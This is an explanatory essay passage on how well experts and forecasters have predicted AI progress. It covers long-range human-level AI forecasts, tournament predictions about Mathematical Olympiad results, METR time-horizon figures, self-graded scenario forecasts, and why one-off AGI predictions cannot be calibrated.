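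Many older forecasts can't be scored yet. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked experts when computers would be as capable as brains. Ray Kurzweil answered 2029, while the economist Robin Hanson said it could take up to four centuries if nobody emulated a brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to take well over 100 years, but he changed the question to include consciousness. Eliasmith's forecast for 2065 can't be scored yet either.

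Short-term forecasts are easier to check, and experts have often underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran the tournament, reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

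The institute's 2026 panel made a similar mistake. When the survey opened in April, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would pass eight hours in about six months.

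Forecasters who expect rapid change have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as their scenario predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. A larger group's forecasts for 2025 were better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The same group expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by about 2030.

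Experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks are not necessarily too cautious about AGI, because benchmark scores and general competence have not risen together. Machines won olympiad medals well before they could learn a job as most adults do. Someone could have been far too pessimistic about machines' progress in mathematics and still be right about how long they will take to replace a manager or a nurse.

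Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no resolved predictions of AGI to test their methods against. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Nobody can check an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 in this way, because it is a forecast of a single event.
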